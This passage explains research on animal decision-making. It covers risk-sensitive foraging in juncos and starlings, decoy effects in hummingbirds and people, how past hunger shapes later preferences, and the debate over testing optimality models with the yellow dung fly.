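Even for prey that stay put, energy per unit of time may be the wrong currency. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, points out that animals prefer food that comes soon and respond to how variable it is, whereas the traditional models ignore when food comes within the period they average over. Suppose trials are 30 seconds apart, and a starling that responds within a second can have one pellet after 3 seconds or two after 10. If we ignore the second it takes to respond, two pellets give 0.05 pellets per second over the whole cycle, and one gives 0.03. The formula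 in Shapiro and colleagues' paper leaves out the gap between trials, so it gives the two pellets a value of 2/11, or 0.18, and the single pellet 1/4, or 0.25. A bird that followed it would usually take the single pellet and eat less over the day.

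## Foraging for variable rewards, by energy budget or by a rule of memory

If one feeder always gives three seeds and another gives none or six with equal probability, most of the animals tested prefer one of the two, according to *Recent advances in our understanding of risk-sensitive foraging preferences* (Bateson, 2002). A forager that maximized its average intake would have no preference, because both feeders give three seeds on average. Biologists call this sensitivity to variability risk-sensitive foraging. "Risk" here means variability, not danger, so a risk-averse animal prefers the constant feeder and a risk-prone animal prefers the variable one. Some biologists explain the preference by what the animal needs to survive, and others by how it remembers what it has been given.

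### When a hungry bird should gamble

In 1981 David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that must store enough energy by dusk to last the night. Suppose the bird has time for two more visits to a feeder. One feeder gives four seeds a visit. The other gives one or seven with equal probability, which also averages four. Two visits to the constant feeder bring eight seeds. Two visits to the variable feeder bring two seeds a quarter of the time, eight half the time and 14 a quarter of the time.

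| Seeds needed by dusk | Chance of survival, constant feeder | Chance of survival, variable feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 100% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 25% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% |

The bird should therefore gamble if the average intake would leave it short, and avoid gambling if the average would be enough. If it has reserves *x*, gains *g* per hour on average, has *t* hours left and needs *R* by dusk, it should choose the variable feeder when

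*x* + *gt* < *R*

This is the energy-budget rule. The top and bottom rows of the table show its limit. A bird that is certain to survive, or certain to die, whichever feeder it chooses has no reason to prefer either. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* credits this point to Lim and colleagues.

Early critics objected that gambling helps only a bird that is more likely than not to die that day, which should be rare. But the table applies to a bird that sticks to one feeder. A bird that needs ten seeds could visit the variable feeder first and, if it gets seven, collect the rest from the constant one. This plan works half the time. Alasdair Houston and John McNamara showed in 1982 that gambling is much less risky for a bird that is free to switch after good luck.

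### Juncos in the cold

In 1980, Thomas Caraco and colleagues tested the idea on yellow-eyed juncos, small seed-eating songbirds. They changed the birds' energy budgets by varying how long the birds went without food before the trials and how long they waited between trials. The juncos preferred the constant feeder when their intake met their needs and the variable feeder when it did not.

To keep the intake steady, the experimenters made the pause after each meal proportional to its size. Kacelnik and Bateson (1996), in *Risky Theories*, point out that at the variable feeder the delay varied as well as the amount, and either could have affected the birds' choices. Caraco's group removed this problem in 1990 by changing the air temperature instead. The juncos chose between four seeds and a gamble that gave either one or seven. At 1°C, when they needed more energy to keep warm, they chose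 the gamble 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 37 per cent at 19°C.

This is probably the best-known evidence for the energy-budget rule, but the birds had little chance to learn the odds. Each of the three test days began with 16 trials without a choice, half of them at the variable feeder. Many juncos behaved much the same on all three days, so they seem to have settled on a preference after eight visits to the variable feeder. Kacelnik and Bateson calculated that a bird needs 96 visits to estimate a probability of one half to within ten percentage points with 95 per cent confidence.

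Birds this badly informed were not doing the calculations in the table. Their ignorance does not explain why they chose the less predictable feeder more often in the cold, since the training was the same at both temperatures. A rule such as "when it is cold, try the less predictable feeder" would explain it. Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that an animal might use air temperature as a cue to its energy needs, in which case giving it less food in a warm room would not change its preference. The 1980 juncos did respond to food supply, which counts against a rule based on temperature alone, as far as one can trust that experiment.

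### How often the prediction held

Kacelnik and Bateson reviewed 59 papers on 28 species. Nineteen of the studies varied the amount of food and changed the animals' energy or water budgets. Preferences moved in the predicted direction in 14 of these, but only eight found a complete switch from avoiding variability to seeking it. None of the few studies that varied the delay before food found a convincing shift. Kacelnik and Bateson suspected that the true success rate was lower, because failures are harder to publish.

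When Kacelnik and El Mouden reviewed the tests again in 2013, only 10 of 35 studies had found the predicted switch, and the share of failures had grown over time (Houston and Rosenström, 2023, *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*).

Body size may explain some of the failures. Most of the animals that did not respond were larger species, such as pigeons, jays, starlings and rats. A pigeon can live for a long time at 75 to 80 per cent of its normal weight, so a hungry one may be in no danger of dying overnight, in which case the rule would not apply. This is uncertain because researchers had studied variable delays only in the larger species.

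The theory also has several versions, which make different predictions. A shrew that gains energy on average but can starve at any time, not only at night, should always avoid variability. Even a well-fed animal may do best to gamble if extra energy would allow it to breed. Rufous hummingbirds prefer a moderately variable option to both a constant and a highly variable one. One explanation is that they have two thresholds, one for survival and a higher one for reproduction, and that moderate variability sometimes takes them over the second without dropping them below the first. This is plausible, but having several versions makes the theory hard to refute, because a biologist can always attribute a failed prediction to having tested the wrong version.

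*Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) varied how far rats had to travel between patches of food. The rats left variable patches sooner than constant ones when the journey was short, but spent the same time in both when it was long. A long journey makes the environment poorer, so the change is in the direction the budget rule predicts. But the rats only stopped avoiding variability and never came to prefer it.

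### Pea plants that seem to gamble

*Pea Plants Show Risk Sensitivity* (Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh, 2016) reported that pea plants switch between favouring variable and constant rewards, which most animals had not been shown to do. The researchers divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, one constant and one variable. According to Farming News' *Pea plants can gamble*, the plants grew more roots in the variable pot when the average was below 0.01 grams per litre, and more in the constant pot when it was 0.15 or higher.

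A pea plant has no brain to compare outcomes with, so the result is a reason not to infer a calculation from a policy alone. The pattern may not even be an adaptation to variability, since Dener and colleagues acknowledge that it could be a side effect of how roots respond to nitrogen.

Houston and Rosenström doubt that the energy-budget rule applies to plants. For a junco at dusk, only the total number of seeds matters, not the order they came in. A plant that gets its nutrients early can grow larger and use later nutrients differently, so the order matters too. Dener's team measured how well plants did at various constant nutrient levels and used the resulting curve to predict the best response to changing levels. That curve can't show how a plant does when two weeks of low nutrients are followed by two weeks of high nutrients.

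### Errors that grow with the quantity remembered

The energy-budget rule does not explain a broader pattern across experiments. In a 1996 review, animals were mostly risk-averse or indifferent when the amount of food varied, but almost always risk-prone when the delay before food varied. Three studies had tested both kinds of variation in the same species, rats or starlings, and all three found this difference.

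Scalar expectancy theory, which John Gibbon developed in the 1970s to explain how animals time events, is one possible explanation for both halves of the pattern. It assumes that memories of times and amounts contain errors proportional to the time or amount remembered. Evidence for this came from an experiment in which starlings received food at regular intervals until it stopped without warning. The longer the interval, the longer the birds waited before giving up, and the spread of their waiting times grew in proportion.

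Suppose a starling chooses between a fixed delay of 10 seconds and a variable delay of 5 or 15 seconds. It draws one remembered delay at random for each option and picks the option with the shorter one. Suppose its memory errors have a standard deviation of 40 per cent of the true delay, as researchers have estimated for starlings. A remembered 5 seconds is then shorter than a remembered 10 in 87 per cent of comparisons. Errors are larger for longer delays, so a remembered 15 is still shorter than a remembered 10 in 24 per cent of comparisons. On average, the bird therefore chooses the variable option 56 per cent of the time.

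If the numbers are seeds instead of seconds, the same errors make the variable option seem smaller 56 per cent of the time, so the bird chooses it only 44 per cent of the time. The bird's memory of the variable option is skewed, with a narrow peak at the low value and a long tail above the high one. A random sample from it is therefore more often smaller than larger when compared with a sample from the fixed option. This leads the bird to prefer the variable option when it is choosing the shorter wait, but the fixed option when it is choosing the larger meal.

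The bird's reserves play no part in this calculation, so its preference should be the same whether or not it is starving. When juncos choose between a certain four seeds and a gamble on one or seven, the same error size predicts that they gamble 43 per cent of the time at any temperature. The observed 37 per cent at 19°C is close to this. But no error size would make them gamble more than half the time, so the calculation cannot explain the 60 per cent observed at 1°C.

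The mechanism also makes relative variability matter more than variance. The gamble on one or seven seeds has a standard deviation of 3, which is 75 per cent of the mean. If the experimenter adds ten seeds to every outcome, the variance stays the same, but the standard deviation falls to 21 per cent of the mean. The bird should then choose the gamble about 48.5 per cent of the time, up from 43 per cent, which is close to indifference. If the experimenter doubles every outcome instead, the variance quadruples, but the relative variability and the predicted preference stay the same.

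Shafir (2000) and Weber, Shafir and Blais (2004) argued that relative variability predicts the strength of animals' preferences. But in Shafir's model, the energy budget determines whether an animal seeks or avoids variability, and relative variability determines only how strongly. Houston and Rosenström call Shafir's model descriptive. Errors in memory that grow in proportion to the quantity remembered would be one reason for the strength of preference to depend on relative variability.

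Some results contradict the memory account more directly. The account always predicts risk aversion when a gamble has two equally likely amounts and the same average as the fixed option. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies that instead found a preference for the gamble, in pigeons, rats, Siberian jays, several primates and people. Preferences also vary within a species. Rhesus macaques, for example, have repeatedly gambled in laboratory tasks but avoided variability when they foraged in a large enclosure.

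Pigeons also choose too consistently to be comparing single memories. In 2010 James Mazur let them choose between two variable delays, one of which was either 4 or 12 seconds. If the other were either 8 or 24 seconds, a bird with perfect memory that sampled one delay from each option would compare 12 with 8 a quarter of the time and choose the worse option. Mazur's pigeons rarely chose the worse option.

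### Averaging the rate of each reward

An animal might instead divide the food by the wait for each reward and average the resulting rates. If one item of food comes after either 5 or 15 seconds, the rates are 0.2 and 0.067 items per second, which average 0.133. A fixed delay of 10 seconds gives 0.1, so the variable option looks better. Over many trials, however, both options give the same amount of food per second of waiting. Averaging the rates counts a short wait as heavily as a long one, although the short wait takes less of the animal's time. Biologists have argued over this under the name "the fallacy of the averages".

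The memory account also predicts a preference for the variable delay, so the preference alone cannot distinguish the two accounts. They differ on the fixed delay that the bird would like as much as the variable one. If the bird averages rates, this is the harmonic mean of the two variable delays, which is 7.5 seconds for delays of 5 and 15 seconds. If it samples from memory, it is the geometric mean, or 8.7 seconds, because errors in memory are proportional to the delay and so only the ratio between delays matters. These predictions are too close to tell apart easily, but the difference grows when the two variable delays are further apart.

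Bateson and Kacelnik (1995), in *Preferences for fixed and variable food sources*, had already given starlings a choice between five units of food after 20 seconds and the same amount after either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The birds strongly preferred the variable delay, even though it averaged 31.5 seconds. Memory sampling with errors of 40 per cent predicts that they would choose it only 52 per cent of the time. In the other half of the experiment, the delay was fixed and the birds chose between five units of food and a variable amount of either three or seven. Their choices showed no clear aversion to the variable amount, although they responded to it less readily. Here sampling predicts that they would choose the variable option 46 per cent of the time, which is easy to mistake for no preference.

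*Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) adjusted a fixed delay in response to each bird's choices, to find the length at which the bird chose it as often as a variable delay. Six starlings chose between the fixed delay and one that was either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. The fixed delay became a second longer if a bird chose it twice in a row, and a second shorter if the bird chose the variable option twice in a row. To check the method, the experimenters first used it with two fixed delays, keeping one at 20 seconds and adjusting the other. The adjusted delay settled at an average of 21.8 seconds, not significantly different from 20.

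The table compares the result for the variable option with the predictions. In the second row, each wait includes the 40 seconds between trials and 5 seconds of feeding, but not the moment the bird takes to respond.

| How the bird might value the options | Fixed delay worth the same as 2.5 or 60.5 seconds |
|---|---|
| Total food divided by total time | 31.5 s |
| Average of the rates, over the whole trial | About 20 s |
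| Samples from memory | 12.3 s |
| Average of the rates, counting only the wait for food | 4.8 s |
| Observed in the starlings | 5.6 s |

The starlings' choices were close to the average of the rates when each rate was calculated using only the wait between choosing and eating. They seemed to ignore the time after the meal, which a bird maximizing its long-term intake would count. From the intervals between prey that starlings experience on natural pasture, Bateson and Whitehead calculated that birds choosing this way would take in significantly less energy than birds that maximized long-term intake.

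Kacelnik and Bateson suggest that the preference is a by-product of how animals learn which cues predict food. The sooner food follows a cue, the more it strengthens the bird's association between the two. This effect falls steeply at first as the delay grows, then more slowly, so a few quick rewards make up for many slow ones. The bird updates the association when the food arrives, so the time afterwards has no effect. It could store the result as a single value for each coloured key, much as a model-free learner does, without remembering the delays themselves.

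Houston and Rosenström object that a learning rule need not weight past rewards equally. Most such rules give more weight to recent outcomes. If a variable option gives nothing for a long run of trials and then two items each time, a learner using such a rule will value it at close to two. If the two-item trials come first, it will value the same option at close to zero.

Averaging rates also explains less about variable amounts. If every meal takes the same time to eat, three or seven units after 20 seconds have the same average rate as five, so the bird should be indifferent. It should avoid variable amounts only if larger meals take longer to eat. This may be why bumblebees strongly prefer flowers that always hold 0.1 microlitres of nectar to flowers that hold 1 microlitre a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. A full flower takes longer to drain, which lowers its rate. When researchers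 later varied the sugar concentration and kept the volume constant, bees showed no aversion to variability.

Making the long delay more common would also separate the two mechanisms. If the 60.5-second delay comes three times as often as the 2.5-second one, the average is 46 seconds. A bird that averages rates should still value the variable option like a fixed delay of 8.9 seconds, and so strongly prefer it to a fixed delay of 46 seconds. A bird that samples from memory would draw the long delay three times out of four. If its errors were only 10 per cent, it would choose the variable option 27 per cent of the time.

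### The choice after a win or a loss

The energy-budget rule applies to variation that an animal cannot predict. If a feeder's delays alternate strictly between short and long, a bird knows how much food it will have by dusk and faces no risk. *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1997) tested whether starlings treat predictable and unpredictable delays differently, and they did not do so in the way the theory predicts. Starlings might still have evolved to respond to risk, since predictable variation is probably uncommon in nature and a rule that treats all variation as risk would usually work.

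The order of an animal's choices may be more informative than its average preference. Under the energy-budget rule, a bird in the two-visit example that gets seven seeds on its first visit should switch to the constant feeder, because it can now reach its target safely. A loss never gives it a reason to leave the variable feeder, because losing only makes its position worse. A bird that learns from reward should instead return to the variable feeder after a win and leave it after a loss.

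Rats that have just won a gamble are very likely to choose it again. Monkeys and people often stay after a win and switch after a loss, according to Houston and Rosenström, who recommend that researchers report whole sequences of choices. These results favour learning over the budget rule, but probably few of the subjects were near starvation, where the rule makes its strongest predictions. A fairer test would record each choice a small bird makes in the cold, late in the day, after it has made enough visits to learn the odds. If the bird gambles until it has enough food for the night and then stops, learning from reward alone would not explain its behaviour.

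## Decoy options and the effect of past hunger on choice

A junco that gambles in the cold may still assign each feeder an absolute utility. That utility could vary with the bird's current needs, but it would not change when a third feeder was added, or depend on how hungry the bird had been when it first tried the feeders. Animals have seemed to violate both predictions, but some of the apparent violations came from how experimenters trained the animals.

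### What fixed values rule out

Suppose a bird values option A at 3 and option B at 2, and chooses each in proportion to its value, so it takes A 60 per cent of the time. If an experimenter adds C, which the bird values at 1, the shares become 50, 33 and 17 per cent. The ratio of A to B is still three to two, as the constant-ratio rule predicts. A weaker requirement, called regularity, is that adding an option must not increase the share of any existing option. A bird with fixed values could break the constant-ratio rule if it sometimes mistook C for B, because C would then take most of its choices from B. It still could not break regularity, because the mistakes would not bring A any extra choices.

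Fixed values also require transitivity, which means that preferences cannot run in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002), in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, cite experiments in which honeybees and gray jays had circular preferences among foods that differed in two ways. *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice* found no circular preferences, but its mice chose between rewards that differed only in volume or only in probability. A mouse that just compared the rewards with each other could also have ranked them consistently. Violations of transitivity seem to be fairly rare overall, according to *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*.

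### An option that is worse than only one of the others

Suppose one beer scores 70 for quality and costs £3, and another scores 50 and costs £2. Some people will pay extra for the better beer and some won't. A shop then adds a third beer that scores 65 and costs £3.20. It is worse and more expensive than the £3 beer, but it is better than the £2 beer. An option that is clearly worse than one alternative but not the other is called a decoy. If each buyer assigned every beer a fixed value, the decoy might take a few sales from the other two beers but could not increase the sales of either.

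In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported that decoys do increase the share of the option that beats them, here the £3 beer. In the explanation that Bateson and colleagues considered best supported, people rank the options on price and on quality, then add up the ranks. Without the decoy, the two beers tie, because each ranks first on one attribute and second on the other. When the decoy arrives, the £3 beer keeps its ranks, but the £2 beer falls from second to third on quality, so the £3 beer comes out ahead. This rule of thumb uses each beer's rank among the others without assigning a value to the beer itself.

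Researchers have since found the effect in choices among lotteries, batteries and romantic partners, and in purchases in real shops. But in 2014 Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported that it mostly disappeared when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a number for each attribute. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect occurs only when people notice that the decoy is worse and have no strong preference beforehand. This is a reasonable defence of the original finding, but it makes the effect less general. The difference between tasting and reading numbers also matters for animals, which have to taste their options.

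### Hummingbirds that moved the wrong way

Bateson and colleagues tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta on two artificial flowers, one with more nectar and the other with sweeter nectar. They also tested a decoy, which had less nectar than the sweeter flower and was less sweet, but was sweeter than the other flower. Each bird learned which coloured ring marked which flower. The table gives each flower's average share of the last 100 choices, and the shares that the constant-ratio rule predicts given that the decoy received 17 per cent.

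| Flower | Contents | Share without decoy | Predicted share with decoy | Observed share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, weak | 45 µl, 30% sugar | 59% | 49% | 54% |
| Small, strong | 15 µl, 40% sugar | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| Decoy | 10 µl, 35% sugar | – | 17% | 17% |

The decoy did change the birds' preferences, but in the opposite direction to people's. It increased their preference for the large, weak flower instead of the small, strong one, which was better than the decoy. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds attended mainly to volume, which varied far more than sugar content. The decoy would then have seemed most like the small, strong flower, and most choices of it would have replaced choices of that flower. A bird that gave each flower a fixed value but confused the two small ones would show the same pattern.

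The evidence against regularity is weaker. Neither original flower's average share of choices rose. Seven birds chose one of the original flowers more often after the decoy was added, but for three of them the increase was only one to three percentage points, which could easily be chance.

Sharoni Shafir, Thomas Waite and Brian Smith reported in 2002 that honeybees and gray jays also changed their preferences when a third option appeared. In 2011 Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman found the same in a slime mould, a single-celled organism. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts the slime mould with house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants, whose colonies kept their preferences in some such tests, and explores whether simple rules of positive feedback, where each move towards an option prompts more moves towards it, explain the difference. Bateson (2002) found an intermediate result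 in starlings, which broke neither transitivity nor regularity but preferred their favourite option to their second favourite more strongly when a third was present.

### Training that changes how hungry the birds are

People can read about a decoy, but a bird has to learn about it by eating from it, which changes how much it has eaten. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004) argued that these differences in food intake could explain why animals' choices appear irrational. Similarly, a diner may reasonably prefer lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, because the diner's state changes over the meal.

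Researchers trained starlings on two main options that gave the same amount of food per second of waiting. Each bird also encountered one of two decoys, in separate stages of the experiment.

| Option | Units of food | Wait | Food per second of waiting | Food per second, including 60 s between trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 s | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 s | 0.5 | 0.031 |
| Decoy for Large | 5 | 20 s | 0.25 | 0.063 |
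| Decoy for Quick | 1 | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.016 |

Each decoy is clearly worse than only one of the main options. The decoy for Large gives as much food as Large after twice the wait, but it gives more food than Quick. The two decoys are equally poor by the measure in the fourth column, but the decoy for Large gives five times as much food as the other, so birds trained with it are better fed.

The researchers first left out the decoys and gave ten starlings the extra food that each decoy would have supplied. The birds chose Large more often when they had received less extra food, so hunger alone could change their preference. The decoy for Large is supposed to draw birds towards Large, but the extra food that comes with it should make them choose it less often.

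Twelve other starlings then trained with the decoys themselves. Six of them received no extra food to offset the difference in intake between the stages. These birds tended to choose Large more often in the stage with the poorer decoy, as would be expected if hunger, rather than the attraction effect, drove their choices, though the difference narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06). The researchers also found a significant violation of regularity when they compared choices without a decoy in one stage with choices including a decoy in the other. The other six birds received supplements that equalized their intake across the stages, and all of these differences disappeared.

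In both groups, the researchers also compared trials with and without the decoy within a single stage, when the birds were equally well fed. A bird that judged each option against the other lit options should have chosen differently on the two kinds of trial, but none of the comparisons showed a significant difference. With six birds per group, however, the experiment could have missed a shift as small as the one in the hummingbirds, where the large flower's share of choices between the two original flowers rose by about seven percentage points.

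Well-fed starlings may choose the poorer option more often because a wrong choice does them less harm. If each extra unit of food is worth less to a bird with larger reserves, the difference between Large and Quick matters less too. McNamara and Houston proposed the same explanation for the errors great tits make when choosing prey. The starlings also took longer to start pecking when they had eaten more, so they may simply have paid less attention.

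Schuck-Paim and colleagues used the same idea to reinterpret two earlier results. Waite had let one group of gray jays choose 25 times between one raisin and three, while another group chose between two options of one raisin each. Both groups then chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where a jay would presumably feel less safe. The group used to single raisins chose the three raisins more often. Waite read this as a bias caused by the earlier options, but the jays in that group had also collected only about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the other group, so they had more to gain from three more.

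The hummingbirds may also have been hungrier with the decoy present. Bateson and colleagues estimated that the large, weak flower gave 92.0 joules per second, the small, strong one 81.9 and the decoy 59.5. Weighted by the birds' choices, the average was about 88 joules per second with two kinds of flower and 84 with three. A hungrier bird might have turned more to the richest flower, as these birds did. But the difference is only about 5 per cent, which a wild bird that feeds about every ten minutes could make up by returning slightly sooner.

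A preference shift is therefore evidence of irrationality only if the animals were equally hungry in both conditions, which many of the experiments did not ensure. Schuck-Paim and colleagues do not claim that hunger explains every case, and it cannot explain one later result. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* tested the innate preferences of nematode worms, which needed no training. When the third option was a plain solution, about twice as many worms went to one smell as to another. When a third smell replaced the solution, the preference reversed by about two to one, although only about 10 per cent of the worms went to the new smell. The second smell's overall share also rose, which violates regularity. The paper traces the effect to interactions between smells inside single sensory neurons. The worms' choices therefore depended on which alternatives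 were present, but the worms need not have compared the worth of those alternatives.

### Preferring what one found when hungry

The effect of past hunger on choice is harder to reconcile with absolute utility than the effect of present hunger. In the usual experiment, an animal meets one option only when hungry and another only when well fed, though both give the same food after the same wait. The experimenter then offers the two together, sometimes when the animal is hungry and sometimes when it is not. An animal that chooses by absolute utility should have no preference in either state.

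Barnaby Marsh and colleagues reported in 2004 that starlings preferred the option they had previously encountered when hungry. In 2006, Lorena Pompilio, Alex Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same in locusts, and *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* notes that the locusts' preference did not depend on how hungry they were at the test. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues report that fish also show this preference, and that animals have chosen the option they had encountered when hungry even when the alternative was more profitable.

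This would happen if an animal remembered how much each meal had improved its condition. Suppose the benefit of energy reserves is their square root. A bird with 4 units in reserve that eats 5 more goes from a benefit of 2 to 3, so it credits that option with 1. With 20 units in reserve, the same meal would raise its benefit from 4.47 to 5, a gain of 0.53, and even a meal of 8 units would add only 0.82. If the bird met the 5-unit option when it had 4 units and the 8-unit option when it had 20, it would later choose the 5-unit option, although the 8-unit option would leave it better off whatever its reserves.

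*Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes an experiment by Aw and colleagues in which animals learned about one option while hungry and another while well fed. When tested, they preferred the option they had learned about while hungry, whether or not they were hungry then. This counts against the alternative explanation that animals more easily recall what they learned in the same state, because the preference should then have reversed when they were well fed.

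Another explanation is that hunger distorts memory, so that a starling remembers a 10-second wait as shorter if it was hungry at the time. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* rejects this for the starlings because the timing of their behaviour showed that they knew the waits were equal. They seem to remember accurately how long each option takes, but to choose by a value they formed when they learned about it. A starling that planned would instead use the remembered wait to work out what each option is worth now. Choosing by the older value looks more like model-free learning.

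Past effort affects choice much as past hunger does. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that had to make 16 one-metre flights for food marked by one cue and four for identical food marked by another. The birds later preferred the cue that had followed 16 flights. If the longer journey left a bird worse off, the food would have improved its condition more.

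The other options present during learning can also shape the value an animal stores for an option. Pompilio and Kacelnik reported this in starlings in 2010, and it would explain the preference that Vasconcelos and colleagues found between two symbols with the same 10-second delay. *Bumblebees retrieve only the ordinal ranking of foraging options when comparing memories* found that when bees meet an option in a new setting, they remember only its rank in the original one. In *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, Kuo and Chiao (2020) found that learning can lead cuttlefish to choose less food. Cuttlefish normally choose two shrimps over one, but after six rounds in which they were rewarded for choosing one shrimp over none, they tended to choose one over two. Cuttlefish that ate six small shrimps beforehand without this training still chose two, so fullness did not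 explain the change.

Storing the wrong value may still be a good rule in the wild. Fawcett and colleagues describe evolutionary simulations of a world that shifts slowly between rich and poor periods. The best food differs between the two, and the animal cannot tell directly which period it is in, but hunger is a cue that the period is poor. Selection favours animals that learn more strongly from food found when hungry, because choosing correctly matters most in poor periods. An experimenter who makes the animal hungry by withholding food breaks the link between hunger and the state of the world, much as Tinbergen broke the link between fir cones and the location of the wasp's nest when he moved the cones.

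### Food that may disappear

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* that an animal maximizing its rate of food intake can violate both transitivity and independence from added options. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, this requires only that the options available now indicate what will be available soon and that at least one option takes a different time to handle from the others.

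A case much simpler than their model illustrates the idea. A shorebird has five seconds before a wave covers its food. A shrimp yields 6 units and takes 3 seconds to eat, a crab yields 8 and takes 5 seconds, and a worm yields 3 and takes 2 seconds. If the bird sees just a shrimp and a crab, or just a crab and a worm, it should eat the crab. But if it sees all three, it should take the shrimp first, because it will then have time for the worm and get 9 units in total. Adding the worst item has moved the bird's first choice from the crab to the shrimp. An experimenter who recorded only the first choice would report a violation of regularity.

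In this example the bird eventually eats the worm, but an option may matter even if the animal is not choosing it. In *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization* (Houston, McNamara and Steer, 2007), the presence of such an option can make a risk worth taking now because it protects the animal against a run of bad luck later.

The economist Herbert Gintis, quoted in Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), sees nothing anomalous in such results. He argues that a shrimp followed by a worm is a different option from a shrimp alone, so the experimenter has wrongly counted two options as one. Fawcett and colleagues similarly argue that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, which can include a single choice between strategies for a whole life. A bird could rank those strategies consistently and still appear inconsistent from one meal to the next.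 An animal without a fixed ranking of foods may therefore still be optimizing, so the lack of one is much weaker evidence of how it chooses.

Changing how long the food stays available, but not the food itself, would help distinguish such an optimizer from an animal that compares ranks. Nature News reports that Latty suggested something similar, training animals on items with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. One group of birds could learn that whatever they leave stays within reach, and another that everything disappears after the first choice. An optimizer that had learned this should respond to the worm only in the first group, while a bird that compares ranks should respond the same way in both, since the amounts and eating times are the same. Making every item take five seconds to eat should also remove the optimizer's reason to respond, but the remaining difference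 in food should still influence a bird that compares ranks.

Even if the worm's effect persisted in both groups, that would not show that the birds were wrong to be influenced by it. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* presents a model in which such reversals maximize expected value even when there is no risk that the options will disappear. The birds might also have inherited a rule suited to places where food that is present now tends to stay, which they would follow in the laboratory whatever the experimenter taught them. Fawcett and colleagues expect such biases to be stronger in animals that live on clumped, short-lived food, such as fruit or nectar, than in grazers. Comparing species could test this, provided the experimenters kept all the animals equally well fed.

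## The dispute over testing optimality models

Great tits that keep eating a few poor mealworms do not fit the diet model, but biologists can attribute this to sampling, bad estimates or confusion and still hold that the birds forage as well as they can. Biologists have argued since the 1970s over whether adjusting a model in this way is good science. One of the models they have adjusted most often concerns the yellow dung fly, *Scathophaga stercoraria*.

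### A fly that stops six minutes early

Female dung flies lay their eggs in fresh cowpats, where males wait to mate with them. Most females already carry sperm from earlier matings. The longer a male copulates, the more of that sperm he displaces and the more eggs he fertilizes, although each extra minute adds less than the one before. Afterwards he guards the female while she lays, then searches for another. To maximize the rate at which he fertilizes eggs, he should stop copulating when another minute would fertilize fewer eggs than he averages per minute over mating, guarding and searching.

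Geoff Parker measured these gains by irradiating some of the males, as he recounts in *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two "Seminal" Publications*. Eggs fertilized by irradiated sperm did not hatch, so he could tell which male had fertilized which eggs. On average the last male to mate fertilized over 80 per cent of the eggs still to be laid, and a male gained about 0.23 eggs per minute of reproductive activity. In 1976 Parker and Stuart used the stopping rule to calculate the best copulation time. They predicted 42 minutes, and the flies take about 36, according to *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020).

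How bad a miss is that? Charnov and Parker (1995), in *Dimensionless invariants from foraging theory's marginal value theorem*, give the share of eggs that the last male fertilizes as 1 − *e*^(−*ct*), where *t* is the copulation time and *c* is the rate of sperm transfer. The product *ct* is about 2.2, so the share is 89 per cent. If *t* is 36 minutes, *c* is about 0.061 per minute. A male who spends *s* minutes searching and guarding for each female then fertilizes eggs at a rate proportional to

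(1 − *e*^(−*ct*))/(*s* + *t*)

This peaks at 42 minutes if *s* is about 155. A male who stops at 36 minutes gets 99.4 per cent of the maximum. At 0.23 eggs per minute, he loses about one egg every eleven hours. Any copulation time between 32 and 55 minutes gets him at least 98 per cent of the maximum.

Because the payoff curve is so flat, the six-minute gap is poor evidence either that the flies fall short of the optimum or that they reach it. The model does predict roughly the right duration, when it might have predicted five minutes or three hours, but even that depends on the inputs. If the last male fertilized 80 per cent of the eggs after 36 minutes, instead of 89 per cent, the same formula would predict 52 minutes.

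Parker and his colleagues later revised the model's assumptions. Small males copulate for longer than large ones, which makes sense because they transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find a female. But the model predicted considerably longer copulations for very small males than anyone observed. In the original model, incoming sperm pushed old sperm straight out of the female's stores. Studies of tissue sections and labelled sperm then showed that the male's sperm first enters another chamber, the bursa, and that the female's own movements carry it into storage. With this change, the predictions came close to the observed times for males of all natural sizes. The revision is a good one because the evidence for it was independent of the copulation times it had to explain.

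In one experiment, flies copulated about 10 per cent longer when there was no dung nearby. According to Simmons and colleagues, the optimality model predicts shorter copulations away from dung if every male meets virgin females equally often in both places, but probably longer ones if some males specialize in searching away from dung. Unless somebody measures where individual males search, the model can fit either longer or shorter copulations.

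But changing the currency does not always make a model fit the data. *On the copulation duration of the yellow dung fly (scathophaga stercoraria)* assumes that males do as well as they can over a whole day and takes their sperm reserves into account. It predicts that larger males copulate for longer, but Simmons and colleagues report the opposite.

### Replacing one adaptive story with another

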